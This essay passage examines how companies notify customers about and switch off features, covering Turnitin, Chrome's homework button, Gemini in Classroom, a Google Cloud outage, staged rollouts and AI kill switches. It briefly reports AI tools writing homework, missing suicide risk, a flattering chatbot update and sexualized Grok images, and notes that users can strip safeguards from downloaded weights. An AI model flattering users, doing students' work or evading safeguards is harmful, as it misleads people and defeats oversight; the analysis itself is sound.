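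The University of Southampton decided to leave Turnitin entirely after the 2026–27 academic year. In October, Luckhurst (2026) reported in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* that Newcastle and Westminster had also decided not to renew their contracts. In November, Times Higher Education reported in *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026) that University College London had joined the universities reviewing their use of Turnitin.

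Turnitin has since promised more notice than it gave in 2023. It told Queen's University in Canada that it would not change the license before September 1, 2027, and would give at least 30 days' notice of any change (Reilly, 2026, *Turnitin proposal to train AI on student work draws criticism*). The first promise is much more useful, because 30 days is still short for a university that has to consult its lawyers and staff and possibly find another supplier.

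### Chrome's homework help button

On September 2, 2025, Google introduced a "homework help" button that appeared in Chrome's address bar when students visited course websites such as Canvas. Pressing it opened Google Lens, an image search tool, which read the page and could suggest an answer. The Washington Post's *Teachers got mad about a cheat button in Chrome* (2025) describes students seeing the button during quizzes. Emory University's *What is Google's "Homework Help"?* (2025) found that the tool's answers seemed accurate on general-knowledge multiple-choice questions and math problems, but less so on open-ended questions.

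Students could already get answers from Lens or from a chatbot in another tab. The button made this easier and showed the option to students who weren't looking for it. Some might also have assumed it was an approved part of the course, just as people often read a default as a recommendation.

Google said that students valued tools that helped them learn visually, and that it was testing an easier way to open Lens. D2L, a course software company, passed on a message in *Google Lens Homework Help Feature Update* (2025) in which Google also described the button as a test. Testing on some users first can limit harm, but universities had not agreed to a test during their quizzes and didn't know which students had the button.

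### Why universities could not turn it off

A university can control Chrome on its own computers and in browser profiles where students sign in with an account it manages. Most university students use their own laptops, often with a personal Google account. Lesley University's *Advisory* told students that the feature was on by default and that the university could not disable it on their devices. Emory estimated that more than 40% of its Canvas users were on Chrome on any given day.

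Students could turn Lens off themselves, but this did little for the universities, because a student tempted to cheat has no reason to remove the button. The person who can turn off the Gmail summaries is usually the one they bother. With Lens, students controlled the setting, but much of the harm fell on teachers, who could no longer trust the results, and on classmates who did the work themselves.

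Universities therefore had to work around the button. They could require a lockdown browser, which blocks other programs during a quiz, but Emory noted that this worked only for quizzes and didn't stop students from using a second device. In *How can we detect or disable Google's new "Homework help"*, a discussion started by thompsli (2025), a teacher asked whether quiz logs could reveal use of the button, and the makers of Canvas pointed to the same kind of software. Some monitoring services updated their products to detect or block the button, but only universities that used those services benefited.

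### Who should have been told

Universities had a strong claim to advance notice, because they paid for Turnitin and were responsible for how their teachers used the scores. Students weren't customers, but they had a claim too, because a false flag could affect their degrees. Turnitin could not easily contact every student, so it needed to give universities enough time to tell them.

The Chrome button affected the university, but the university had not bought the browser for students' own laptops, so Google had no contract to change and no administrator to email. (Schools are Google's customers for Google Classroom, where the company later changed the default for Gemini.) Google can't notify every organization that a browser update might affect, but it designed this button to appear on course websites, so it could have predicted who would object.

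Google also had an easy way to reach universities. Half of college students in the US and Canada use Canvas, so a message to its maker and a few competitors would have reached most universities. Those companies passed on Google's explanations after the release, and they could have passed on a warning the same way. With a month's notice, teachers could have moved important quizzes into the classroom or set up lockdown browsers, though notice alone would not have let universities turn the feature off.

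Leaving the button off quiz pages would have protected more people than any warning. Chrome already recognized course websites to display the button, so this seems technically feasible, though not perfectly reliable. After the complaints, the Lens team said it was exploring this option.

### How each reversal came about

Ian Linkletter, a librarian at the British Columbia Institute of Technology who had urged Turnitin to delay its detector in 2023, alerted the Washington Post to the Chrome button. Several days after the newspaper contacted Google, the company said it had paused the button but did not promise to keep it off. By September 19, 17 days after the button's official release, the University of California, Berkeley, was reporting that it had disappeared from Canvas pages, according to The Cheat Sheet's *Google's Cheat Button Is Not Gone After All* (2025).

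Google removed only the shortcut. Students could still open Lens from Chrome's menu and ask about the page, as UM Academic Technology's *Information and guidance on Chrome Homework Help* explained to University of Missouri staff. The Washington Post found no public reports of students cheating with the button, but it was early in the school year, and a correct answer from Lens looks the same as a student's own.

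Turnitin never withdrew its detector, so universities turned it off one at a time, and some took more than three years. Each could weigh the false accusations against the cheating that the tool might catch, and Melbourne and Washington State reached different conclusions. Leaving the decision to each university also meant that students at slower ones remained subject to the detector for much longer. Google's single decision protected all students at once, including those whose universities had never noticed the button, but it depended on a newspaper taking an interest, and Google could reverse it just as easily.

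## Gemini in Google Classroom and the default for schoolchildren

In August 2026, Google extended an AI feature in Google Classroom, a website where teachers post assignments and students hand them in, from adult students to students of all ages. Schools were Google's customers and had a setting to control this feature, whereas universities had no way to turn off Chrome's homework help button on students' own laptops. However, the Classroom feature was on by default, and Google announced the launch date only six days ahead. In November, the company promised to keep its AI tools off for schoolchildren until a school turns them on. Applying the same rule to Google Search started a second, larger dispute.

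### What Google announced in August

Google (2026) posted the notice on its Workspace updates blog on August 4. Starting on August 10, Gemini in Classroom would be available to students of all ages in universities and in schools from kindergarten to 12th grade. Until then, only students aged 18 and over could use it.

The feature is a tab that connects a student's coursework to the Gemini app, a chatbot that can turn class materials into flashcards or a practice quiz, and to Gemini Notebook, which makes study guides and audio summaries from documents. When a student picks an assignment, Classroom adds its title, instructions and materials to the prompt. Students can also open "Learn with Gemini" on Classroom's redesigned homepage by hovering over an assignment that is due soon.

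A student got the feature only if the school had Gemini in Classroom on and also had the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook on for that student. So nothing changed for children at a school that had never given students either tool. If a school had already turned Gemini in Classroom off for students, it stayed off.

### How many students got it

In *Google Forcing AI on Students Is BS*, a post on the EFF's blog, Mir (2026) wrote that Google had activated Gemini for 150 million K-12 students. The post links this claim to Google's notice, which doesn't contain the number. The figure seems to be Google's count of everyone who uses Classroom, which *Google will cut off search access for students* (Associated Press, 2026) gives as 150 million students and teachers worldwide.

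The number of children who got the feature must be smaller, because the 150 million total includes teachers, university students and children whose schools had kept the tools off. If 90% of the 150 million are students, 85% of those students are under 18, and 30% of those children attend a school that had given them access, then about 34 million children got the feature. These shares are invented. The last one matters most, and Google does not seem to have published it.

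Until August, Google limited Gemini in Classroom to students 18 or older. The Associated Press reported this as a limit on Gemini generally, but Google had opened the Gemini app to teenagers' school accounts two years earlier, according to Data Phoenix's *Google is enabling Gemini access to teens*. The app was off by default so that administrators could decide if and when to turn it on. Some students under 18 had therefore been using Gemini at school for a long time, and in August they got a version built into their coursework.

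### How an old permission came to cover younger students

Before August, a student had Gemini in Classroom if all of these were true:

student role in Classroom + Gemini in Classroom on + (Gemini app on or Gemini Notebook on) + aged 18 or over

Google removed the last condition and left the others alone. No administrator had to touch a setting for the result to change.

A school district might have left the Gemini in Classroom setting on, as Google had preset it, because the setting did nothing for anyone under 18 and nobody had a reason to look at it. The district might separately have turned on the Gemini app for its high school students after some discussion. On August 10, the two settings together would have put a chatbot next to every 15-year-old's assignments, a step the district had never discussed.

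Google had also been widening permission to use the Gemini app. In 2025, its *5 new ways we’re helping students and young people learn and grow* described the app as a core service for schools and said administrators' controls would soon cover younger students' accounts. It is unclear whether a school that had turned the app on for teenagers had to do anything else before younger children got it.

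Google can fairly argue that these administrators had already made the main decision, because the new tab let students do nothing they couldn't already do by pasting an assignment into the Gemini app. But a school might reasonably accept the app and refuse the tab, because a link beside an assignment due tomorrow will probably get much more use than a separate app, and it reaches students who weren't looking for help.

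Google also extended schools' existing "on" settings to cover more children, but left "off" settings unchanged. It could avoid this by treating each new age group as a separate permission that is off by default. Schools that wanted the feature for everyone would have to change one setting, and their students might wait a few days for it. Mir similarly asks for controls that a school can set once and then forget.

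Schools can't count on Google to give them the more cautious default, either. In June, Google's *Make Gemini more helpful and relevant to your teaching goals* (2026) announced a related tool for teachers and adult students that would be on by default for education customers and off for everyone else. This is probably because few businesses use Classroom. But Torney, who works at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, sees a pattern in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* of Google adding features to student accounts and leaving administrators to notice. Torney's other example is a new setting, also on unless someone opts out, that uses students' saved activity and location data to personalize recommendations.

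### Release tracks and six days' notice

Customers on Google's Scheduled track normally get many new features at least a week after those on the Rapid track, so a cautious district can first see how they work elsewhere. Google removed this delay for Gemini in Classroom, as it later did for the Gmail tools. The rollout began on both tracks on August 10, with the feature due to appear within one to three days, and the mobile version followed on both on August 17. With the usual one-week delay, a district on the Scheduled track would have had 13 days before the rollout began instead of six.

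August 4 was a Tuesday and August 10 a Monday, so an administrator who read the notice the next morning had three working days. In early August, many school employees are on vacation and the rest are preparing for the new school year. Turnitin gave universities 14 days' notice.

Google's *Launch Guide* (2026), written for an education technology conference in June, gave some earlier warning. It lists Gemini in Classroom for students of all ages. Its heading reads "now available", but the column next to it reads that the feature "will be" available, and the guide gives no start date. It also doesn't give the default setting, although it does for a different feature that was on from the start. An administrator who read the guide closely could have learned at least 40 days ahead that the change was coming, but not that the feature would be on by default.

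The change still caught schools unprepared, according to the title of an Education Week article, *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026). It is unclear whether Google also wrote to administrators directly, but Torney notes that several administrators told the New York Times they had learned about the change only afterward.

The previous year, Google had announced that Gemini would be on by default for the start of the 2025 school year, then didn't follow through. This may have made matters worse, because someone who had prepared for that change would have had less reason to act on a vague line in a conference guide.

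### What a district has to do before the launch

A district that wanted to keep the feature from children under 18 had to do roughly the following:

1. Someone reads the notice and checks three settings (Gemini in Classroom, the Gemini app and Gemini Notebook) for each group of students.
2. An administrator creates an organizational unit, a folder of accounts that share the same settings, containing only students under 18, and turns the feature off there.
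3. The administrator checks for exceptions. A unit normally inherits its settings from the unit above it, unless someone has overridden them. Students can also get the feature through an access group, which cuts across units.
4. Someone signs in with a test account to make sure the feature is gone. Google warns that some settings take up to 24 hours to change.
5. The district tells teachers and parents what it has decided.

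The second step is easy for an elementary school but tedious for a high school. In a district with 1,000 seniors, almost three turn 18 on an average day, so a unit of students under 18 is always slightly out of date. Most districts would probably find it simpler to turn the feature off for all students.

That takes a few minutes, so six days is plenty of time for it. Making the decision properly takes much longer, because a district may want to hear from teachers, parents and its lawyers, and a change this visible could go to the school board. A board that meets every two weeks has about a 43% chance of meeting within a given six-day period, and one that meets every 30 days has a 20% chance.

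The best response was therefore to turn the feature off and decide later whether to use it. But this could work only in districts where someone saw the notice in time and felt entitled to override Google's default. If the feature had been off by default, every district could have taken its time to decide without having to turn anything off.

### How districts responded

Some schools welcomed Gemini. Jiang's article shows a social studies class at Plymouth High School in Ohio using the app for the first time on August 28, with a teacher supervising and teaching students how to write good prompts. Such a lesson might be a considered way to introduce the app.

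By contrast, the two largest districts in the country announced limits on September 2, according to Ross (2026), in *How Will Google’s New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?*. New York City announced restrictions on generative AI tools for students from kindergarten through eighth grade, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium. It is unclear how much the Classroom change influenced these decisions. The announcements came about three weeks after the launch, and large districts usually need longer than that to write a policy, so they were probably already working on one.

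Los Angeles also had a problem that no Classroom setting could solve. Google Search now puts AI Overviews, which are short AI-written answers, above many of its results and offers a chatbot called AI Mode, so a district that bans AI tools but allows Google Search still gives students both. Los Angeles has reportedly used another company's app to block the overviews since it introduced its restrictions (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*).

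Meltzer (2026) reported in *Google promises to stop doing students’ homework for them* that the Trump administration was considering making internet subsidies for schools conditional on limits on technology or a right for parents to opt out.

### The November announcement

On November 3, Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, announced in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (2026) that Google would change its approach to school controls. Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search would all be off for K-12 student accounts "until school administrators explicitly turn them on" (quoted in Schwartz, *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*, 2026).

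This was what critics had been asking for with the three AI tools. NPR's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026) reports that a California parent who runs the advocacy group Schools Beyond Screens was excited when she first read that schools could turn AI off. The problem was the fourth item on the list, Search. Phillips told Meltzer that a school that only wanted AI off could choose not to have Search. The Associated Press reported that students would lose Search unless their school also accepted Google's AI tools.

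Within three days, Google clarified that schools could turn on Search, Gemini and Gemini Notebook separately. According to *Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains* (2026), the company said this was not a change of policy, and it still offered no version of Search without AI. The table compares schools' options as first reported and as later clarified.

| What the school wants for students | As first reported | After the clarification |
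|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Search | Yes | Yes |
| Search without Gemini | No | Yes |
| Search without AI answers | No | No |
| Neither Gemini nor Search | Yes | Yes |

The clarification mattered a great deal to a district whose main objection was to the chatbot in Classroom, but it didn't help Los Angeles, which wants what the third row describes.

Google also plans to change how AI in Search works for students. Guided Learning, an existing Gemini mode, takes a student through a problem with questions and examples. Meltzer reports that it will replace AI Overviews on school accounts, but the text Schwartz quotes limits step-by-step help to cases where Google's systems recognize "certain types of homework help". Ross, citing other reports, describes Guided Learning as one of two settings that a school could choose. Depending on which account is right, a student who asks about the causes of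 a war may or may not get this help.

### What has taken effect

None of the new controls had arrived by early December 2026, so a school that has done nothing since August still has Gemini in Classroom on for every student with access to the other tools. Ross expects the controls in early 2027, and Google has promised schools more details before then. Guided Learning had begun to appear in Classroom assignments by early November, and Google planned to start testing it in Search at a few American schools later that month.

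If the controls arrive on January 1 at the earliest, schools will have had at least 59 days' notice, almost ten times as much as in August. They may need it, because a default of "off" is risky for a service that students already use every day. A district that overlooks the messages about Search will have students who can no longer use Google Search on their school accounts, while one that overlooks the messages about Gemini will only keep a chatbot out of its classrooms.

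The effect of turning Search off is also about to change. Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users* explains that when administrators turn Search off now, students can still search and get AI Overviews, but Google stops using information from their accounts or saving anything to them, much as if they had signed out. Under the new rule, Ross writes, students will see a message that Search is unavailable through their school account. Some districts may have turned Search off years ago for privacy. If Google reuses the old setting, their choice will start to block Search altogether, just as an old "on" setting started to cover younger students in August.

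### When turning AI off also removes Search

An off setting gives a school real control only if the school can use it without giving up too much. Let v be how much more Google Search is worth to a school than the next best search engine, and let a be the value the AI answers add, which is negative if the school thinks they do harm. If the school can switch the two separately, it turns the AI on only when a is above zero. If one setting controls both, it turns them on whenever v + a is above zero, even if a is negative.

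Suppose a school values Search at 10 points and the AI answers at −4. With separate switches, it would get 10 points by keeping Search and refusing the AI. With a single switch, it gets 6 points by accepting both or 0 by refusing both, so it accepts. The school would turn both off only if the AI answers did more than 10 points of harm.

This also makes the figures hard to interpret. If 95% of districts turn Search on next year, Google could report that 95% of districts chose AI for their students, when many of them chose a search engine. When a feature is on by default, the default effect makes it hard to tell whether people want it. Here administrators will actively choose, but their choice still won't show what they think of the AI.

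The strength of the pressure depends on v. Eisha Buch of Common Sense Media told Meltzer that the chance of schools avoiding Google Search was "slim to none". Ross is somewhat more hopeful. Schools that refuse will keep Classroom, Docs and Drive, and their students can use other search engines. But someone has to check each alternative for privacy, compatibility with the school's systems and AI features of its own, and this extra work is hardest on small districts.

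Gmail's smart features, which also sort people's mail, create a milder version of the same problem. Turning them off leaves someone with a messier inbox, while a school without Search has to change how students do research.

Phillips said that AI is deeply integrated into Search and that Google can't just turn it off. This is probably partly true, because search engines have long used machine learning to rank results. But nobody is asking Google to remove that. Schools object to the written answers and the chatbot, which are much more recent. Los Angeles has reportedly found a way to hide the answers without Google's help, and Google's plans for Guided Learning imply that it can change what the AI shows to student accounts. Ross points out that deep integration doesn't show that an option without generative AI is impossible. It may just be a product that is expensive to build and maintain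 and that Google would rather not offer.

### The case for Google's approach and the objections to it

In its educational argument, Google first concedes the critics' main point. Kevin McKee, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, told Meltzer that companies by default train AI models to do the work for the user, whereas students have to do it themselves to learn. On this view, the solution is a better tutor. If Guided Learning makes students work through a problem, it could give them patient individual help that few schools can pay for.

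Students will also find AI whatever their school does. Microsoft and OpenAI aim their school products more at teachers, but a student can open ChatGPT on a phone. A school account at least has an administrator, and Common Sense Media, one of Google's harshest critics, acknowledges that the school version of Gemini protects students' data better than the consumer version and isn't presented as their friend.

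CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* reports that, after consulting administrators and teachers, Google wants schools to control students' access to AI. The November plan fits that aim well for Gemini, because the tutor will be off unless a school turns it on.

Most of the objections are about who decides. Before the clarification, Melinda Person, the president of New York's state teachers' union, accused Google of holding school districts hostage to force AI into classrooms. Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, made the same hostage comparison on November 13, after the clarification. She also thought the timing was deliberate, since the country's two largest districts had just restricted AI. The evidence that it was deliberate is circumstantial, and Google had other reasons to act that autumn, including the anger over its August launch.

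Mir, writing for the EFF, argues that Google skipped a debate that schools, teachers and parents were still having. Even after the clarification, schools had to accept generative AI or remove Google from their classrooms. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, objected that Google was using its monopoly in search to make schools adopt another product. She was responding to the original condition, and her argument is weaker now that schools can refuse Gemini and keep Search. It still applies to the AI answers, which come with Search whether or not a school wants them.

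A district could think Guided Learning is excellent and still agree with all of these objections. Google says that schools should have control over AI in their classrooms, and it is hard to see why that principle should apply to a chatbot in one tab but not to the AI answers in another.

Google's August change is easier to defend than much of the coverage suggested, because the feature reached only students who already had access to one of its AI tools. The short notice is harder to defend. The feature doesn't seem to have been urgent, and if Google had waited until October, students would have gone without the flashcards for only a couple of months.

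### Evidence on harm and learning

The most detailed evidence on whether the tools harm children or help them learn comes from Common Sense Media's tests. In January 2026 its institute rated the K-12 version of the Gemini app "high risk". According to Torney, the app treated a sixth grader and a high school senior the same. It would write a full essay when asked, because students could easily leave Guided Learning. In conversations on 13 mental health topics, it missed signs of psychosis and mania, and sometimes described symptoms as strengths. Administrators could not stop students from using it to talk about mental health.

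The AI in Search did worse, and in July Common Sense Media (2026) called it an unacceptable risk. AI Overviews and AI Mode completed all 180 of the homework assignments that the testers tried. They also failed in all five categories of severe harm, including by missing signs of suicide risk. If those assignments are typical, the AI probably refuses fewer than 2% of such requests. In PBS's *Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children, new report finds*, Justin Reich, who studies educational technology at MIT, called the results deeply disturbing. The article also cites a Common Sense Media survey which found that three quarters of American children aged 9 to 17 used AI summaries in search results.

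eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* reports that Google disputes the Search assessment. The article adds that AI answers vary between attempts, so outsiders may struggle to reproduce a particular failure. Common Sense Media also designed the tests itself and campaigns for stricter limits on children's technology. Still, finishing all 180 assignments is a clear result, and anyone can check it with a worksheet.

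These tests measure how the tools respond to adult testers, not what happens to students. A child may not ask for a finished essay, and a child in distress may talk to someone else. The tests suggest that some students are harmed, but they don't show how often. They also provide little evidence about the August change, since most of the failures were in products that students could already access.

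The evidence that Guided Learning works is thin too. In its June guide, Google calls it "proven to drive learning outcomes" but gives no figures. Common Sense Media hasn't published a separate review of it, though its testers thought the original version showed promise. The November changes could fix one weakness the testers found, because Gemini in Classroom will run in Guided Learning mode whenever a school turns it on, but students who want an essay written for them can still use another chatbot.

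Google's test of Guided Learning in Search could help settle the question. The company says it will use the test to collect feedback from educators, who can report whether students like the tool and whether it gets in the way. To find out whether students learn more, Google would have to give the tool to a randomly chosen group of classes, withhold it from the rest, and then assess all the students without it. If Google finished such a study before the new controls arrive, administrators would have more evidence when they decide whether to turn the tools on.

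## Staged release and kill switches in the Google Cloud outage of June 2025

On June 12, 2025, much of Google Cloud, which rents computing power to other companies, failed for several hours. Google had released the faulty code in stages and had built a kill switch for it, so the outage is a good test of both precautions. AI played no part in the outage, but Google published its timing almost to the minute in an incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints. Apple and X don't seem to have published anything similar about their delays.

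### How the fault got through a staged rollout

Requests to Google Cloud services go through a program called Service Control, which checks whether the customer is authorized and within its quota. On May 29, Google added a new kind of quota check. It released the code region by region and nothing went wrong, because the code ran only after a certain kind of policy change and nobody made one during the rollout.

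Someone changed a quota policy on June 12, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, and the new policy contained blank fields by mistake. Google copies quota policies to all its regions within seconds. In each region, Service Control tried to read the blank fields and crashed, then kept crashing when it restarted.

The rate of harm (r) rose above zero only after the slow rollout of the code had finished, when the data that triggered the fault went out all at once. By then the number of users (N) was at its maximum.

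With a feature flag, Google could have installed the code everywhere and then turned it on for a few projects at a time, starting with its own. Google thinks it would then have caught the fault during internal testing. That would have required someone to test a policy with blank fields, which might not have happened. Even without that test, a flag would have limited the damage, as long as the new check was on in only a few regions by June 12.

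Google has since promised to put every change to critical programs behind a flag that is off by default, and to copy data between regions gradually. Flags can also cause outages. Google Cloud (2025) reports that on May 19 a configuration change mistakenly disabled a flag, which led to problems with its virtual machines for 8 hours and 42 minutes.

### Forty minutes to disable, two more hours to recover

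Google calls its kill switch a "red button". The table shows how long each step took, assuming Google counted the recovery time from the start of the crash.

| Step | Finished, in minutes after the crash | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | 2 | 2 minutes |
| Find the cause and decide to act | 10 | 8 minutes |
| Prepare the red button | 25 | 15 minutes |
| Disable the new check everywhere | 40 | 15 minutes |
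| Recover in the slowest region | About 160 | 2 hours |

Nobody at Google seems to have spent time arguing about whether to act on the outage, whereas Apple took more than a month after the BBC's complaint to suspend its AI news summaries. Everyone agrees that failed requests are bad, but a company may doubt that an AI feature is faulty at all.

Disabling the check took half an hour even though the red button already existed. *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025), a post on the engineering blog Surfing Complexity, describes it as odd that Google had a red button but no flag, because in the author's experience engineers build the button on top of the flag. A flag might have reduced the preparation needed.

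Recovery was slowest in large regions such as us-central-1, in Iowa, where many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database table they all read. The usual remedy is for each copy to wait a random time before it tries again, and longer after each failure. Spreading the requests from 1,000 copies over 100 seconds, for example, reduces the load from 1,000 requests in the first second to about 10 a second. Service Control lacked this feature, so engineers had to slow the restarts and send some traffic to other databases.

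A kill switch that took effect instantly at minute 10 would therefore have saved 30 minutes, while an orderly restart could have saved up to two hours in the slowest region.

Many customers waited even longer. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) records 2 hours and 56 minutes of disruption at GitLab, which hosts software projects. According to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), Google took 7 hours and 27 minutes to mark the whole incident as resolved. Google's first public notice came about an hour after the crash, because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. An alarm or a kill switch is much less useful if it depends on the system that has failed.

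### What happens in a staged rollout

Engineers call the first group to get a new version the *canary*, after the birds that miners used to detect gas. The rest of the service, which keeps the old version, is the *control*. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for reliability engineers, describes a process that goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers choose a few measures, such as failed requests and slow responses, and decide how much worse each may get.
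2. They give the new version to a small share of users or traffic.
3. They compare the canary with the control over the same period. If the canary does much worse, they pause and roll back, or a person investigates.
4. If the two are similar, they enlarge the canary and repeat the comparison, adding measures that need more data.

In Google's example, a new version fails 20% of requests and gets 5% of the traffic. The failure rate for the whole service is only 1%, which engineers could mistake for noise. Splitting the figures by version makes the fault obvious. Comparing the service before and after a change is less reliable, because people use software differently on a Monday than on a weekend.

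Google suggests using no more than about a dozen measures. If the limits are too strict, good releases fail the test and engineers start to ignore it.

Canary releases catch only some faults. In Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*, the navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users would notice.

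Standard measures also provide little information about AI errors. The software that wrote "Netanyahu arrested" presumably ran at normal speed and reported no error. To stop a rollout over false summaries, a company would need a different measure, such as the share of randomly sampled summaries that human reviewers find misleading.

### How many exposures it takes to see a harm

Suppose each use of a feature has the same small probability p of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no harm in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, that must equal 0.05:

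(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

For a harm that strikes once in 10,000 exposures, n is 29,956, or about 30,000.

The same calculation works in reverse, so if nobody comes to harm in n exposures, we can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is no higher than about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained this "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, written for surgeons who were reporting no serious complications from keyhole surgery. They applied the rule to published series of operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

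If a company tries a feature on 30,000 people for a day and sees no harm, the daily rate of harm could still be 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 10 million users would experience 1,000 harms a day.

This is a good reason to increase the size of a release gradually. If a stage of n exposures causes no harm, the rate of harm is probably below 3/n, so a stage ten times as large should cause no more than about 30 harms, whatever n is. With stages of 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000 people, a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000 would most likely appear in the second stage and affect about three people.

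These numbers hold only if the company recognizes every case. If only one in 20 harmed people reports the harm, the company needs 600,000 exposures for a 95% chance of receiving at least one report.

A harm that also happens without the feature is even harder to detect. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people misses a deadline on an ordinary day, and faulty email summaries raise that to 1.1 in 1,000. The summaries then harm 1 person in 10,000, as before. But the company can't tell which missed deadlines the summaries caused, so it has to compare the rates among people with and without the feature. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, it would need about 1.6 million people in each group.

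### Harms that a pilot misses

A three-day release stage will miss a harm that takes a month to appear, whether the stage includes 30,000 people or 30 million. The Australian nursing student accused of using AI waited six months for her university to clear her, far longer than most pilots last.

Some harms don't appear in a company's metrics, and a metric can improve as the harm grows. People may rate a flattering chatbot highly, which was part of the problem with the ChatGPT update that OpenAI rolled back in 2025. X announced record engagement while Grok was producing millions of sexualized images, so a rollout set to stop only when engagement fell would have continued.

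A canary release can miss harm to non-users because it compares people who have the feature with people who don't. The woman in a Grok image could be in either group, or not on X at all, and her complaint would not count against the new version unless someone traced the image back to it. A company can catch more of this harm by taking complaints from anyone, recording which version produced each output, and having people review a sample. It also has to hold the rollout at some stages for longer than its engineers would like.

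### Setting the pace with a risk budget

Many companies choose the size of each stage by rule of thumb. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, propose a way to calculate it. The company first sets a budget B, the largest total loss it will accept, and a tolerance δ, the highest acceptable chance of going over it. Losses count as negative numbers. If R is the total effect on everyone who gets the new version, compared with how they would have done on the old one, the release must satisfy:

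P(R > B) ≥ 1 − δ

Before each stage, the algorithm estimates the effect per user from the results so far. It then picks the largest group that keeps the chance of going over budget within that stage's share of δ. The group never exceeds half of the users in a stage, because an even split gives the most precise comparison.

One of the paper's simulations has a budget of 500 points, a tolerance of 1%, and ten stages of 500 users each. Splitting the tolerance evenly gives each stage about 0.1%. At the start the company knows almost nothing, so the algorithm allows for a wide range of effects, with a standard deviation of about 14 points per user. That implies a 0.1% chance of losing more than about 44 points per user. Dividing the 500-point budget by 44 gives about 11, so the first group is 11 of the stage's 500 users.

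The size of the second group depends on how those 11 do. The table uses the same formula and assumes that the users who kept the old version scored zero on average.

| Average effect on the first 11 users | Second group, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| 1 point better | 242 |
| 1 point worse | 115 |
| 10 points worse | 27 |

Even when the first users do slightly worse, the group grows about tenfold, because a loss of 1 point each for 115 people would use less than a quarter of the budget. The method limits the total loss but does not stop at the first sign of harm, which is sensible for small annoyances. For serious injuries, someone would have to decide how many points an injury is worth, and the result would depend heavily on that number.

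The algorithm can also miss rare harms. If a feature badly harms 1 user in 10,000, the first 11 users will almost certainly be fine, and the algorithm could then expand the group to 242 because of their good results. A company worried about such harms should also apply the rule of three.

Li and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations for each of five kinds of data. With a tolerance of 5%, releases went over budget about 1.2% of the time in four of them. The method failed in the fifth, where the effect got worse at every stage, because it uses past results to predict the next ones. It also assumes that giving one person the new version does not affect anyone else. So this method, too, fails with slow harms and harms to other people, although it is much more careful than a fixed schedule such as the seven-day one in Apple's App Store.

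### Which parts of an AI product a company can switch off

An AI feature usually has several parts that a company can change separately, if its engineers have built it that way.

| Part | What the company can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Send requests to an earlier model | Faults that both models share |
| System prompt, the standing instructions the model gets before each conversation | Edit or restore the text without retraining the model | Behavior the model learned in training |
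| Tool access, such as searching the web or sending email | Withdraw one tool | Harmful text or advice |
| Interface, such as a button or tab | Remove or hide it | Other routes to the same function |

A kill switch that disables only the harmful part of a feature preserves most of the benefit. Meta, for example, kept its image model and removed only the ability to mention other people's accounts. But a narrow switch can leave another way to reach the same function. After Google hid Chrome's homework button, students could still open Lens from a menu.

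A system prompt written for a new model may work badly with the old one, so a safe rollback restores a combination of parts that the company has tested together.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also switches its safeguards separately, much like feature flags for different topics and customers. In June 2026 it released one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic, the public version, Claude Fable 5, works with separate AI systems called classifiers that look for requests about topics such as hacking and biology. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead, and the user is told. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Approved organizations get Claude Mythos 5, which has some of the safeguards lifted. Biology researchers were to get a version with the biology safeguards off and the hacking ones still on.

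A safeguard can itself fail. On February 27, 2026, a configuration change disrupted the safety filter that serves all of Google's Gemini models, according to Google Cloud (2026). An automatic alert reached engineers after 17 minutes, and they rolled the change back, but full service took 1 hour and 58 minutes to return. Customers got error messages, which suggests that Gemini did not answer requests the filter could not check.

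After the June 2025 outage, Google promised that Service Control would let requests through when a check fails. That is reasonable for a quota check, since at worst someone uses too much computing for an hour. But if a filter that blocks instructions for making weapons fails, an outage is probably better than letting requests through unfiltered.

### Why nobody can call back downloaded weights

All these switches work because the model runs on computers that the company or its partners control. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer within days of releasing them. The US government had ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that it cut off everyone to make sure it complied. Anthropic later restored both models.

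A company can't do this with a model that people have downloaded. The *weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, and they fit in files that anyone can copy. Someone who has the files and suitable hardware can run the model without contacting the company. Deleting the download page stops some new users, but people who already have the files can share them. The company can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it, and people who want to misuse the model have a reason to keep the old one.

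Safeguards are weaker for the same reason. A classifier on the company's servers does not check requests to a private copy, and a user can delete a system prompt or retrain the model to ignore its limits. In the first section's formula, T has no limit for these copies. The number of users may fall as better models appear, but the company can't bring it to zero.

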